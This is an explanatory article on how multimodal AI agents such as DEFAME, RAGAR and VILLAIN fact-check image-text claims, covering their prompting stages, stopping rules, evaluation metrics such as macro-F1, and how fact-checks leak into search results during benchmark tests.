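# Multimodal AI agents that fact-check text and image claims: how they work and how accurate they are

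## What does checking a claim with an image involve?

Multimodal fact-checking agents are programs that judge whether a claim that comes with a picture is true. Developers build them by connecting a multimodal model, which is a large language model that takes both images and text, to search engines and other software so that it can look for evidence. The input is typically a social media post with a photograph and a sentence or two about what it shows. The agent then gives a judgement with written reasons.

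An image-text claim is a statement that depends on one or more accompanying images for its meaning or credibility. The usual test is whether the claim would stop making sense, or lose its evidence or much of its force, if the images were removed. A stock photograph that only decorates an article does not meet this test.

About 80% of the claims that professional fact-checkers found false or misleading in recent years relied on images, video or audio. This estimate comes from *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), for which trained raters reviewed 135,838 English-language fact-checks published up to November 2023. Later papers sometimes apply it too broadly. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives it as a share of all online claims, but it covers only those that fact-checkers chose to examine and found false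 or misleading. The estimate also includes video, which overtook still images in 2022.

### How an image-text claim can be false

In the simplest case, the picture is genuine and the statement next to it is wrong. *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026), a study of posts on X, includes a post announcing that the Chinese AI service DeepSeek was now "BANNED on ALL Apple + Google devices". The attached image was a news item whose headline covered only app stores in Italy and some other countries. A checker has to read the headline, confirm that a news outlet published it, and find out which countries had acted, all from written evidence.

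An out-of-context image is a genuine image presented with a false claim about what it shows, or when or where it was taken. On 11 September 2026 a TikTok account posted a photograph of a person falling from a building, with the words "we remember 911". The photograph was taken in Lahore, Pakistan, in May 2013, during a fire in a government building that killed 25 people. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), an article by a fact-checking website, cites as proof a Fox News report from the day of the fire, which carried the same photograph uncropped, with a news agency caption giving the place and date. Searching the pixels for signs of forgery would not have exposed the false claim, because the scene was real.

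An edited image is a real photograph that someone has partly changed to support a claim, and the most convincing evidence of the change is the original. A picture that circulated in September 2026 appeared to show a microphone casting a moustache-like shadow on the face of Alice Weidel, who leads the German party AfD. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) compares it with the original photograph from a 2016 party congress, which shows the microphone but no shadow, and with video of the same event. Finding an older copy of the picture would not have been enough, because the edited version had been on Reddit since 2021.

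An AI-generated image has no original to find. After riots in Paris on 17 October 2026, an account on X posted a picture that it claimed showed an 80-year-old couple whom rioters had robbed and stripped. According to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), the file contained SynthID, a digital watermark that several companies' image generators add to their output. OpenAI's Verify tool also identified the picture as made with OpenAI software.

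This kind of evidence shows how an image was made, but not whether the event it depicts happened. The picture of the elderly French couple was fake, but nobody had established whether the accompanying claim that they were attacked was true. A French television journalist had said on air that he had read about such an attack in a police message. Lead Stories called the story unverified, and *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026), by the British charity Full Fact, found no official reports confirming it.

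Some researchers therefore score the parts of a claim separately. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, a collection of 25,000 claims from fact-checking organisations, put four questions in order:

- Is the image or video authentic?
- Does the claim present it in its correct context?
- Is the text true?
- Does the claim mislead by leaving something out?

Each answer is a score from −1 to +1, where 0 means complete uncertainty. The overall score is the lowest of the last three scores. It excludes authenticity, so an AI-generated picture doesn't necessarily count against the claim if the post openly presents it as AI-generated.

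How common each kind of falsehood is depends on which posts or fact-checks are studied. Dufour and colleagues found that false context was the most common image manipulation in fact-checks throughout the period they studied, and that AI-generated images were rare until spring 2023. Borenstein and colleagues found a different order in 26,979 posts from January 2021 to January 2026 to which X users had attached corrections. The largest category, with over 7,000 posts, was pictures that give a slanted impression, as in the DeepSeek post. This ranking is approximate because a multimodal model, Qwen3.5 27B, assigned the categories, and two human experts who checked a sample agreed with 79.3% of its labels.

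### What a human fact-checker does

A checker rarely knows at the outset which of these problems a post has, and often starts with the picture's history. The standard method is reverse image search, which takes an image and finds web pages with the same or similar images. The checker can use those pages to work out when the picture first appeared, read its original caption, and compare the earlier version with the one in the post for changes.

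Reverse image search works best on ordinary photographs. Dufour and colleagues note that it is less useful for charts, images full of text and screenshots that people have reshared several times. For these, a checker may search for just the photographic part of the image, or search the web for the exact words in it. If the image is a screenshot of a post by a well-known person, checking that person's real account may show whether they posted it.

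The text needs its own investigation, through news reports, official statements, statistics and sometimes a call to an expert. Cao and colleagues recorded which methods professional fact-checkers had used on the 352 test claims of AVerImaTeC, a set of real image-text claims with the evidence for each. Most checks combined several methods:

| Method | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Written evidence | 84.7% |
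| Reverse image search | 67.3% |
| Tracing the source of the media | 26.4% |
| Analysing the image itself | 21.3% |
| Consulting someone | 16.8% |

Fact-checkers use written evidence most often, even when every claim comes with an image. When annotators restated the checks as questions and answers, about three per claim, only 1.6% of the answers were images. Much of the work of checking an image is therefore finding text about it. The percentages come from published articles, which tend to leave out failed attempts. Dufour and colleagues suspect that this happens with reverse image searches, because almost every article that mentions one reports that it succeeded.

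### Agents, verdicts and scores

An agent is a model that works through a task in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. Most actions are calls to tools, which are outside programs such as a web search or a forgery detector. The backbone is the specific model underlying the agent. Swapping it can change the results considerably, so a score means little without the backbone's name. Parametric knowledge is what the backbone learned in training, as opposed to what the agent looks up.

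The verdict is the agent's final label for the claim. Most current tests use four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and misleading or conflicting. The last is for claims that omit something important or have conflicting evidence.

Accuracy is the share of claims that receive the right verdict. This measure is simple, but it is easy to inflate because fact-checkers mostly write about false claims. Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of published fact-checks uphold the claim. In the AVerImaTeC test set, 78.1% of the claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would be right that often.

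Macro-F1 exposes that trick. For each verdict one first works out precision (of the claims that received this verdict, how many deserved it) and recall (of the claims that deserved it, how many received it). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the verdicts' F1 values, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Suppose a test has 80 false claims and 20 true ones. One system always answers "refuted". Another tries to tell the true claims from the false ones and gets some of each wrong.

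| | Always "refuted" | Tries to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| False claims it gets right | 80 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| True claims it gets right | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for "refuted" | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| F1 for "supported" | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The system that always answers "refuted" has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1 on that verdict, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Its F1 on "supported" is zero because it never gives that answer, so the average of the two is 0.44. If the remaining 20 claims were spread over three other verdicts instead of one, the average would drop to 0.22.

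Some papers report weighted F1, in which each verdict counts in proportion to how often it occurs. The same system in the two-verdict example would have a weighted F1 of 0.71. Weighted F1 and macro-F1 are therefore comparable only when the verdicts are equally common.

### Before the agents

Many automatic systems of the early 2020s were classifiers, programs that learn to sort inputs into categories from labelled examples. A typical one converted the image and the caption into lists of numbers, measured how well they matched and flagged poor matches. Researchers often made the false examples by swapping captions among genuine pairs. Dufour and colleagues object that such pairs lack the intent and careful selection found in real misinformation.

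A matching test can miss a false caption. The Lahore photograph does show a person falling from a tall building, so it fits a caption about 9/11 rather well, and only outside information reveals the mismatch. *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2025) adds that these systems gave no explanation a person could follow, so readers had to take the label on trust.

Multimodal models also made it possible to ask a model directly whether a claim is true. In *Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Real-World Fact-Checking*, Geng, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024) gave models an image and the question "Is it true that…?", and asked for a true-or-false prediction, step-by-step reasons and a confidence percentage. The models could not search. Geng and colleagues regarded retrieval as costly and error-prone, and suspected that the knowledge stored in a large model's parameters might be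 an adequate substitute.

GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model from 2023, gave the right answer for 80.0% to 83.5% of the claims in three older collections, where always choosing the more common answer would have scored 50% to 53%. The open models of the time did much worse, and the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 answered "true" to nearly every claim.

Geng and colleagues also tested GPT-4V on 186 claims from fact-checks published after its release, and its accuracy fell to 73.7%. The margin of error for a sample that size is about six points either way, and the newer claims may have been harder in other respects, so the drop is at most weak evidence of contamination, in which a model has already seen the answers in training. One of the older examples is a clearer hint. Shown an image of Barack Obama holding a "Michelle Obama 2020" T-shirt, GPT-4V replied that the image "has been proven to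 be digitally manipulated" and that he had originally held a different shirt. It could not look this up, so it had presumably seen the published fact-check in training.

A model prompted without search cannot reliably check claims about events that happened after its training, and it gives no sources for a reader to check. Braun and colleagues make both objections, and add that relying on memory raises the risk of invented facts. They were presenting a competing design, but *MERIT* (2025), which describes another system with web access, also criticises direct prompting, describing it as moderately accurate and its judgements as inconsistent where the model lacks knowledge.

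RAGAR, which Khaliq, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *RAGAR, Your Falsehood Radar*, built for political claims, added the search. It also used GPT-4V, and worked as follows:

1. The model reads the claim, its date and the image, and writes a description of whatever in the image bears on the claim.
2. From the claim and this description it writes a question.
3. If the question is about the world, the program runs a web search and the model answers from the top ten results. If it is about the image, the model looks at the picture again, together with captions from a reverse image search.
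4. The model checks whether the answers so far are sufficient. If they are not, it writes a follow-up question, up to a maximum of six.
5. It labels the claim supported or refuted, or reports that it has failed to find enough information.

A more elaborate version wrote three questions at each step and kept only the best answer. When the model also checked its own explanation at the end, this version reached a weighted F1 of 0.85 on 300 claims. A simpler method that wrote all its questions in advance, from the claim alone, scored 0.71, so basing each question on the previous answer evidently helped.

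The captions could also help. One claim concerned a man photographed next to Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state. GPT-4V could not name the man from the picture alone, but with the captions it identified him as the Taliban leader Abdul Ghani Baradar.

The score of 0.85 is weaker evidence of how well the system judges images than it appears. Khaliq and colleagues drew their claims equally from two verdicts, and left out every claim that fact-checkers had rated unproven or mixed. (Because the halves are equal, weighted and macro-F1 are the same.) They also acknowledge that most of the pictures showed politicians, political events or government buildings, and might add little to the text. A system could therefore score well on this set while being poor at judging photographs.

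Turning the picture into words also had a drawback, which Braun and colleagues describe as the loss of critical visual information. Their criticism is a little harsh, since RAGAR did go back to the picture for questions about the image. But it had to generate those questions from a description that might have left out the important detail, and it reached its verdict from written questions and answers alone. In the Weidel case, if the description had not mentioned the shadow, nothing would have prompted RAGAR to search for the 2016 original.

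RAGAR also followed a fixed routine. It could choose its questions but had no other tools to choose from, such as a program that estimates where a photograph was taken. Later agents, including DEFAME and MMD-Agent, plan their own steps, and DEFAME gives the model the claim's image throughout the process.

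## How does an agent get from a claim to a verdict?

DEFAME (Dynamic Evidence-based Fact-checking with Multimodal Experts) is a good agent to follow step by step because Braun and colleagues published its code and prompts. It consists of a multimodal model, four tools, and a running document called the record. The model needs no extra training. Most of the published experiments used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Rothermel and colleagues, from the same laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, have since run DEFAME on newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6.

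DEFAME needs the record because a language model retains nothing between calls. The record initially contains only the claim and its image. During the check, DEFAME adds searches, evidence and analysis to it, and includes the current version in every prompt along with the instructions for the current task. The finished record becomes the report that the user reads.

DEFAME works in six stages. The model carries out five of them, and ordinary program code carries out the other.

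| Stage | What the model receives besides the record | What the stage adds to the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Permitted actions, examples, any extra rules | A list of actions |
| 2. Execute | (No call to the model) | Nothing yet: the results go to stage 3 |
| 3. Summarise | A search result and three examples | A summary with its source, or nothing |
| 4. Develop | Instructions only | A short analysis |
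| 5. Judge | Possible verdicts with definitions, any extra rules | An argument and a verdict |
| 6. Justify | Instructions only | A one-paragraph explanation |

Stages 1 to 5 form a loop that DEFAME can run up to three times. Stage 6 runs once, after the loop has ended.

One of the published reports concerns a photograph of a riot police officer with his boot on a protester's shoulder. The claim, which is true, is that it shows a protest against the 2010 G20 summit in Toronto. The picture is well known in Canada, and *The cop kicking the crowd in that infamous G20 photo*, an article by Davis in the magazine Toronto Life, reports on a lawsuit by the protester in it. The claim comes from VERITE, a test set of 1,001 image-text claims in which some captions are correct and the others misrepresent their pictures.

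### Planning the searches

The planning prompt begins by stating that the available knowledge is insufficient to assess the claim. It does so even in the first round, before the agent has looked for anything. The model therefore doesn't get to decide whether to search, only how. Its instructions are to:

- choose only from a list of valid actions;
- write each action in a fixed format, and put them all in one block at the end of the answer;
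- propose "as few actions as possible but as many as needed";
- avoid actions that it has already used, or similar ones.

The list contains four actions. Reverse image search and geolocation, which estimates the country where someone took a picture, start from an image. The other two start from words, with web search finding pages and image search finding pictures.

The closed list and fixed format let a program carry out the plan. A program needs the name of a tool and an input for it, whereas a human assistant could act on "try to find the original photo". The model can still search for any words it likes, so it is instructed to be economical, because every search costs money and adds text for it to read.

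The ban on repetition is meant to stop the agent from rerunning a failed search. DEFAME enforces this partly in code, by tracking past actions and adjusting the list of valid ones, but it relies on the model to detect when a new search is too similar to an old one.

The model writes its plan in plain text, so DEFAME gives each image a number that the model can use to refer to it. The program inserts the image wherever its number appears in a prompt, and the model uses the same number to run a tool on the image. The agent can also run tools on images it finds during the check. For example, it could find a photograph through a text search in one round and run a reverse image search on it in the next.

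For the Toronto claim, the model proposed a reverse image search on the photograph (image 1732) and a web search based on the caption, using the query "G20 summit Toronto 2010 police protest image". Combining the two is sensible because a search based on the caption alone can mislead.

A later misuse of what is probably the same photograph shows how. In February 2022 a Twitter account posted a 2010 picture of Toronto police kicking G20 protesters as if it showed police acting against the "Freedom Convoy", a protest by Canadian truckers and their supporters. Police did use force to clear some of the convoy's protesters, according to the News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, so a search for the post's wording would have found accurate news reports that appeared to confirm it, but a reverse image search could have led to pages from 2010.

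DEFAME's planning prompt has a slot for extra rules for a particular test. The rules for VERITE address this danger by instructing the model to pay equal attention to image and text and to check the context of both.

Models do not always follow the required format. As a fallback, DEFAME searches the model's answer for known patterns, using expressions that Braun and colleagues wrote for the formatting mistakes they had seen. This can recover an answer with a small mistake, but it cannot make up for a model that gets the format wrong most of the time. LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model that they tested in 2025, was so poor at writing actions that DEFAME ran far fewer of them, which is why checks with LLaVA-OneVision finished faster than checks with GPT-4o.

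### Turning web pages into evidence

In the second stage, DEFAME runs the planned actions. Each of the three kinds of search returns at most three web pages, so if the decisive article ranks fourth, the agent will see it only if it later tries different search words. The program downloads the text and up to 32 images from each page, and cuts off whatever exceeds the model's input limit. Geolocation returns a list of likely countries with a probability for each.

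The model then summarises the retrieved page, using a prompt that contains the page's text, title, links, images and address. The summary must cover anything that might help the check, including relevant images, and give the publication date and the author or publisher where the page has them. It must leave out advertising and anything from outside the page.

If a page contains nothing useful, the model must answer only NONE, and nothing from the page enters the record. One of the three examples in the prompt shows this answer for an irrelevant page. Without this option, a model told to summarise would probably summarise any page, and the irrelevant text would go into every later prompt.

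Summaries keep the record short, but the later stages work from the summaries, not the original pages. If a summary leaves out a date or states something too firmly, the agent has no step for checking it against the original page.

The Toronto record shows a mild form of this problem. The reverse image search led to a Toronto Star article about a $16.5 million settlement between the city's police board and over a thousand people arrested at the summit, and to two smaller sites, Socialist Action and The Analysis News. The summary describes the image as "confirmed" to be from the protests but doesn't include a caption, a photographer's name or a publication date from any of the three. A human checker would want at least one of these. The three sites also may not be independent sources, since they may all have taken the picture and its description from one photo agency.

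The web search found a page from the photo agency Getty Images with pictures of police and protesters clashing at the summit. The summary of this result is more careful and includes a note that the page had no specific details about the photograph being checked.

### Analysing the evidence and choosing a verdict

Next, the model analyses the claim against the evidence in one to three paragraphs ("the fewer, the better"). The prompt calls for step-by-step reasoning, new insights instead of repetition, and links to any web sources cited. If the evidence is insufficient, the model must state what information is missing. The analysis stays in the record, so the next planning prompt includes this description of the missing information.

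DEFAME instructs the model to use only the recorded evidence and common sense, but has no mechanism for checking that it does. If the model memorized a famous photograph during training, its verdict may well rely on that memory.

Braun and colleagues also gave the Toronto claim to GPT-4o with no tools and asked for step-by-step reasoning. It too answered "supported", because the picture fitted the tense atmosphere of the protests, so memory or just the look of the picture was enough to get this claim right. The agent's correct verdict is therefore no evidence that searching improved its judgement, though the searches did supply sources that a reader can look up.

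In the judging stage, the model writes one paragraph on the main findings and another on which verdict fits best. It then gives the verdict between backticks (`) so that the program can find it. Because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, this order makes it give its reasons before it chooses a verdict.

The prompt lists the possible verdicts with a definition of each. For ClaimReview2024+, a set of 300 claims that Braun and colleagues collected for their own tests, the definitions amount to this:

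| Verdict | Definition |
|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence shows the claim to be accurate |
| Refuted | The evidence contradicts the claim |
| Misleading | The claim is misleading or needs more context |
| Not enough information | There is too little information to verify the claim |

The definition of "misleading" is partly circular, and its boundary with "refuted" is unclear. If a post presents the Toronto photograph as a picture from 2022, an agent could label the post "refuted" because the evidence contradicts it, or "misleading" because a genuine picture is giving a false impression. Braun and colleagues found that confusion between similar labels was the most common error in DEFAME's wrong verdicts.

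The judging prompt can also contain extra rules for a particular test:

- For AVeriTeC, a set of text-only claims, the prompt warns against the argument from ignorance, which here means treating a claim as false because nobody has found evidence for it.
- For VERITE, it explains that "out of context" covers two kinds of mismatch: a true image with an altered caption, and a true caption with an unrelated image.
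- MOCHEG, another set of text claims, has no extra rules.

Such rules make sense because each test uses its labels differently, and a model cannot infer how. But the rules for VERITE also contain some information about how its creators made the false examples, which a journalist checking a new post would not have. Braun and colleagues describe DEFAME as working without task-specific tuning. That is true of the model, which they did not train on any of the tests, but less true of the prompts, which include these rules. They tested DEFAME with other parts removed, but not without the extra rules, so it is unclear how much the rules helped.

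For the Toronto claim, the model chose "supported" in the first round, and DEFAME moved on to the last stage, the justification. The model receives the complete record and condenses it into one paragraph with links to the key sources. It is not allowed to add new information, and it cannot change the verdict, so the agent would not search again if the model noticed a gap in the evidence at this stage.

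The summary of the Getty page noted that the page gave no details about the photograph. The analysis and the justification both cited the page as further support for the setting and date but left out this caveat. The full report includes it under the evidence, but someone who reads only the final paragraph would miss it. The verdict was correct anyway, and the reverse image search was much stronger evidence for it than the Getty page.

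### When the agent stops

Braun and colleagues also describe the process mathematically. In slightly simplified notation, let R₀ be the initial record, which contains only the claim. Each round turns the current record into a longer one and produces a verdict y:

(Rᵢ₊₁, yᵢ₊₁) = F(Rᵢ)

The function F stands for the first five stages, one after the other:

1. Plan: choose a set of actions A on the basis of the record R.
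2. Execute: collect the evidence E, which is the result of every action in A.
3. Summarise: add a summary of E to R.
4. Develop: add an analysis of the claim to R.
5. Judge: read R and return a verdict y.

The agent stops after round i*, where

i* = the smallest i for which yᵢ ≠ "not enough information" or i = N

N is the maximum number of rounds, which is three in DEFAME. The final verdict comes from round i*, and the final report is that round's record with the justification added.

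The stopping rule depends only on the label. It does not require a minimum number of sources or a minimum level of confidence, and no second model reviews the decision. **A wrong but definite verdict therefore ends the search just as a correct one does.**

In one published failure, the claim was that a picture showed members of the Air Force Officers' Spouses' Club at a luncheon in Washington on 24 April. The agent's record contains evidence from only one web search, which found an article on the military news site Task & Purpose about a photograph of the club at that luncheon. The model answered "supported". The luncheon photograph exists, but it is not the one in the claim, and the agent had not compared the two. If the model had been less confident, it would have had two more chances to find the mistake, and could have used a reverse image search in the second round.

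The agent also treats "misleading" as a definite verdict, so it stops when the model gives that label. In AVeriTeC, the corresponding label includes claims with conflicting evidence. The agent can therefore stop when two sources contradict each other, even though that is an obvious reason to look for a third.

The label "not enough information" is both a possible verdict and the signal to run another round. It becomes the final verdict only if the model chooses it three times in a row. Suppose a claim cannot be verified, and the model has an 80% chance of choosing this label in each round. If the rounds were independent, the agent would end with the right label only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Real rounds are not independent, because later rounds include the model's earlier analysis in their input, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But the rule still pushes the agent towards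 definite verdicts.

The results on MOCHEG show some sign of this. Braun and colleagues observed that DEFAME with GPT-4o was too confident, giving definite verdicts on claims whose reference answer was "insufficient information". They add that some of those reference answers were out of date. For example, fact-checkers had left a claim about chicken nuggets grown from feather cells undecided before laboratory-grown meat came on sale.

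The limit of three rounds ends the search when nothing turns up. Another VERITE claim concerned a picture of a fishing net and several fish hanging from power lines, supposedly after a road accident involving a fishing boat in August 2020. These were the agent's searches:

| Round | Searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse image search; web search for "fishnet power lines traffic accident fisherman boat August 2020" | Nothing |
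| 2 | Image search and web search with almost the same words | Nothing |
| 3 | Image search and web search with almost the same words | Nothing |

After the first round, the model identified the missing evidence as news reports or eyewitness accounts from August 2020. This was hardly more specific than the claim, and the new searches only left out a word or two. The agent never searched without the date or in another language. The instruction to avoid similar actions evidently had little effect.

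VERITE has no label for insufficient information, so after the third round the agent had to give a definite verdict. The model chose "out of context", reasoning that the claim "appears to construct a narrative around the image without substantiation". The verdict was wrong, and the reasoning was the argument from ignorance that the AVeriTeC rules warn against.

On VERITE, DEFAME with GPT-4o averaged 2.2 searches per claim, compared with 2.0 for a version limited to one round. The small difference suggests that DEFAME stopped after its first verdict on most claims and rarely used all three rounds.

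### Keeping the answer out of the search results

Tests like these mostly use claims that professional fact-checkers have already examined, so an agent with web access could find the published article and copy its conclusion. Its high score would be weak evidence of how well it handles claims that nobody has checked. Braun and colleagues took two precautions against this, but both apply to the search results and neither affects what the backbone retains from its training.

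DEFAME blocks fact-checking websites by removing any search result whose address contains one of 19 listed entries, including Snopes, PolitiFact, Full Fact, Lead Stories and the fact-checking pages of Reuters and the Associated Press. It also removes results from 12 sites that restrict automated access, such as Facebook, X, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit.

Blocking these sites can also remove legitimate evidence. According to Snopes, the picture of the fish on the power lines came from a news video on YouTube. DEFAME could not read either site. When Braun and colleagues repeated the searches by hand, they found only more blocked pages and unrelated ones. In this respect the test is harder than ordinary use, where someone checking the picture could use the Snopes article.

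At the same time, the list lets some fact-checks through. One VERITE claim dates a photograph of the US Supreme Court justice Clarence Thomas and his wife to September 2018. DEFAME concluded that it was from July 2018, and cited a fact-check that USA Today had published in May 2022. USA Today was not on the list. (The agent lost a point for this, because VERITE labels the claim as true. Braun and colleagues looked into it and concluded that the label was wrong.)

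A second leak, which nobody seems to have pointed out, is in a published report about a photograph of Joe Biden kissing a granddaughter at a campaign event. The report's summary of the web search includes a statement that a claim giving her age as 15 is false, which very likely comes from a fact-check of a similar post. The summary links to the Associated Press, whose fact-checks DEFAME blocks at only one web address.

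The other precaution is a date limit. If the claim's date is known, the search tools return only pages published before it. Since a fact-check normally appears after the claim, this should exclude fact-checks from every publisher, including those missing from the list. It also puts the agent in the position of someone who sees the post when it is new. Rothermel and colleagues kept this limit in their 2026 VeriTaS tests. Their search tool fetches ten results for each query, discards those published after the claim, and tries to read the first three that remain.

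Date limits on searches are unreliable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. For each question, they ran 10 to 20 searches limited to pages from before the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated how much each page revealed about later events.

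| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major information from after the date limit | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's ratings are imperfect but good enough to show how large the problem is. On 134 pages that people also rated, the model gave the same score 76.1% of the time, and most of the other scores differed by one step.

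Pages with old dates could contain later information for several reasons. Some had been updated since publication, such as a database of missile launches that was first published in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. Others showed newer links around an old article. A page from 2016 had a "related articles" section with a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. Dates on the pages could also be wrong. One page listed 2020 as the year of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

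The leaks made forecasts much more accurate. On 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.24 when it saw only pages without later information. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25. The model's score improved to 0.11 when it saw the pages that leaked the most.

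El Lahib and colleagues name DEFAME among the systems that rely on this kind of date limit, but their percentages do not apply directly to it. They collected about 100 pages per question, whereas DEFAME reads at most three per search. The 93 questions from 2025 each had at least one page that gave away the answer, but the average was only 2.6 such pages. An agent that reads a handful of pages will often miss them, although search engines may rank them highly. Fact-checking also differs from forecasting because the truth about a photograph is usually settled by the time someone posts it, so the main risk is a later article that debunks the post.

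Old claims are probably the most exposed to later information. When the search was limited to dates before a cutoff in 2021, about 46% of the pages from Google contained some later information, compared with 27% for cutoffs in 2025, presumably because older pages have had more time to change. The claims in VERITE date from 2001 to early 2023.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a stored copy of the web from the right date. DEFAME did something similar for AVeriTeC by searching a fixed collection of documents supplied with the test instead of the live web. Nobody can add a new sidebar to a stored page. But that collection contains the evidence needed for the claims along with about 1,000 unrelated documents. The agent therefore has less information to draw on than the live web offers, but its search is easier because the evidence it needs is certain to be there.

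## What other ways are there to prompt the model?

DEFAME uses one model for every stage of a check and keeps the results in one record. Other developers have the model write questions and answer them, divide the work among agents with different instructions, or put all the evidence into a single prompt. These systems usually differ in backbone model and search tools as well as prompts, so a higher score rarely proves that one way of prompting is better. Ablations are more informative because researchers remove one part of a system and repeat the test.

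### Questions first

A model that is simply asked whether a claim is true may overlook a date or a detail of the picture. Writing questions first breaks the claim into points that the model can look up one at a time. RAGAR wrote each question after answering the previous one. LRQ-FACT, another system from 2024, wrote all its questions in advance. Beigi, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Improve Multimodal Fact-Checking by Asking Relevant Questions?*, describe these steps:

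1. A multimodal model describes the image.
2. A language model reads the news text, but doesn't see the image, and writes five questions about what the image might show.
3. The multimodal model answers them from the image alone.
4. The language model writes five questions about the facts in the text, and answers them from memory or from web pages found through Google.
5. GPT-4o reads all of this and chooses a label.

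The prompt for the image questions rules out names, personal details and questions about who someone is, so a typical question is "How are the people in the image interacting?" The model gets the article as context when it answers but must not rely on it, presumably so that the caption doesn't influence what it reports seeing. But the questions are written without access to the image, so they can miss something odd in it, and LRQ-FACT had no reverse image search to trace an old photograph such as the one from Lahore.

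The last prompt tells the model to choose a label by working through checks in a fixed order. If there is credible evidence against the text, the model labels the text false. If there is credible evidence against the image, it labels the image false. If the two don't match, the label is "mismatch", and everything else is "real". There is no label for insufficient evidence, so a false claim with a matching image is labeled real if the search finds nothing against it.

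Beigi and colleagues compared LRQ-FACT with a generic prompt, using GPT-4o for both. They used samples of 750 to 1,000 items from three collections. MMFakeBench mixes false texts, false images and mismatched pairs, DGM4 consists of news items with altered faces or wording, and Factify supplies a reference document for each claim. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| | MMFakeBench | DGM4 | Factify |
|---|---|---|---|
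| Generic prompt | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Questions answered without search | 0.67 | 0.46 | Not tested |
| Questions answered with search | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

On MMFakeBench, the questions seem to have helped more than the search did. However, the generic prompt had no questions, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test random questions as a control. Some of the gain may come from the labelling rules, or from making the model write more before it decides. The questions also led GPT-4o to label fewer of the benchmark's genuine items as real.

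Cao and colleagues supplied a simple system as a baseline for other teams to beat on AVerImaTeC. It prompts the model with example questions from earlier fact-checks. For each new claim, it finds the three most similar claims in the training set using BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share. It adds the questions that annotators wrote for those three claims to the prompt, and Gemini-2.0-Flash then writes five new ones. If the examples include a question about when a photograph first appeared online, the new questions probably will too.

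The baseline answers each question in one of four ways:

- If the answer is visible in the picture, the model looks at the picture.
- If the question is about the picture but needs outside knowledge, the model reads 30 passages from pages found by reverse image search.
- If the question is about the text, it reads 30 passages found by ordinary web search.
- If the answer should itself be an image, it chooses between two candidates.

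All this material comes from a stored collection that Cao and colleagues prepared for each claim. Gemini-2.0-Flash then gives a verdict based on the answers and writes a justification in a separate step.

Cao and colleagues conclude that borrowed examples lead to better questions, because the two teams with the best question scores (0.89 and 0.81) both used them. This is weak evidence, since the baseline also used them and scored only 0.55, and the two teams had newer backbone models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1.

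A system may not need questions at all. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Take It All* on their own system, ADA-AGGR, which writes one question per claim and runs all its search methods every time. They ran the test on the 152 claims in AVerImaTeC's development set, using a version of Qwen3-VL 8B that they had trained further.

| | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
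| Accuracy | 71.1% | 67.1% |
| Accuracy, counting only verdicts with good enough evidence | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Average time per claim | 475 seconds | 337 seconds |

One accuracy measure improved and the other got worse, and the four-point difference in the first row amounts to six claims. Asking one question per claim therefore took more time but made little difference to accuracy. A series of questions that build on one another might have a larger effect, but none of the teams in the competition tested that separately.

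### Separate reports on text and images

Searches for a single claim can return dozens of passages, some irrelevant and some contradicting each other. VILLAIN, which won the AVerImaTeC competition in early 2026, deals with this by having three agents write reports on the evidence before it writes any questions. Jung, Yoon and Park (2026) call them agents in *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC*, but each is a single call to Gemini-2.5-Pro with its own instructions and doesn't choose tools or decide when to stop.

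| Agent | Evidence it receives | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Ten passages found with the claim's words | Check the factual statements and list missing information |
| Image | Ten passages from pages with the same or a similar image | Check whether they "explain or contradict the visual elements" |
| Cross-modal | All the passages, plus retrieved images | Compare the sources, reconstruct the events and flag unreliable outliers |

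A fourth agent turns the reports into question-answer pairs, five at a time, until there are 20. It writes both the questions and the answers after the searches are over, so the questions organise the evidence but don't guide the search. Its prompt requires every pair to serve "as a logical premise supporting your final decision", which pushes the model towards a conclusion before the verdict stage.

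The fifth agent selects the ten best pairs and gives the verdict. It receives the claim and the pairs but not the reports or the web pages, so it cannot recover anything the earlier agents left out. The whole process takes eight calls to the model.

One published example is a photograph that supposedly shows a 101-year-old woman who has just given birth to her 17th child. It actually shows Rosa Camfield, an American, with her great-granddaughter in 2015. A satirical website later attached the picture to an invented story about an Italian mother. The cross-modal report correctly separated the sources that repeated this story from those that debunked it, and the verdict was "refuted".

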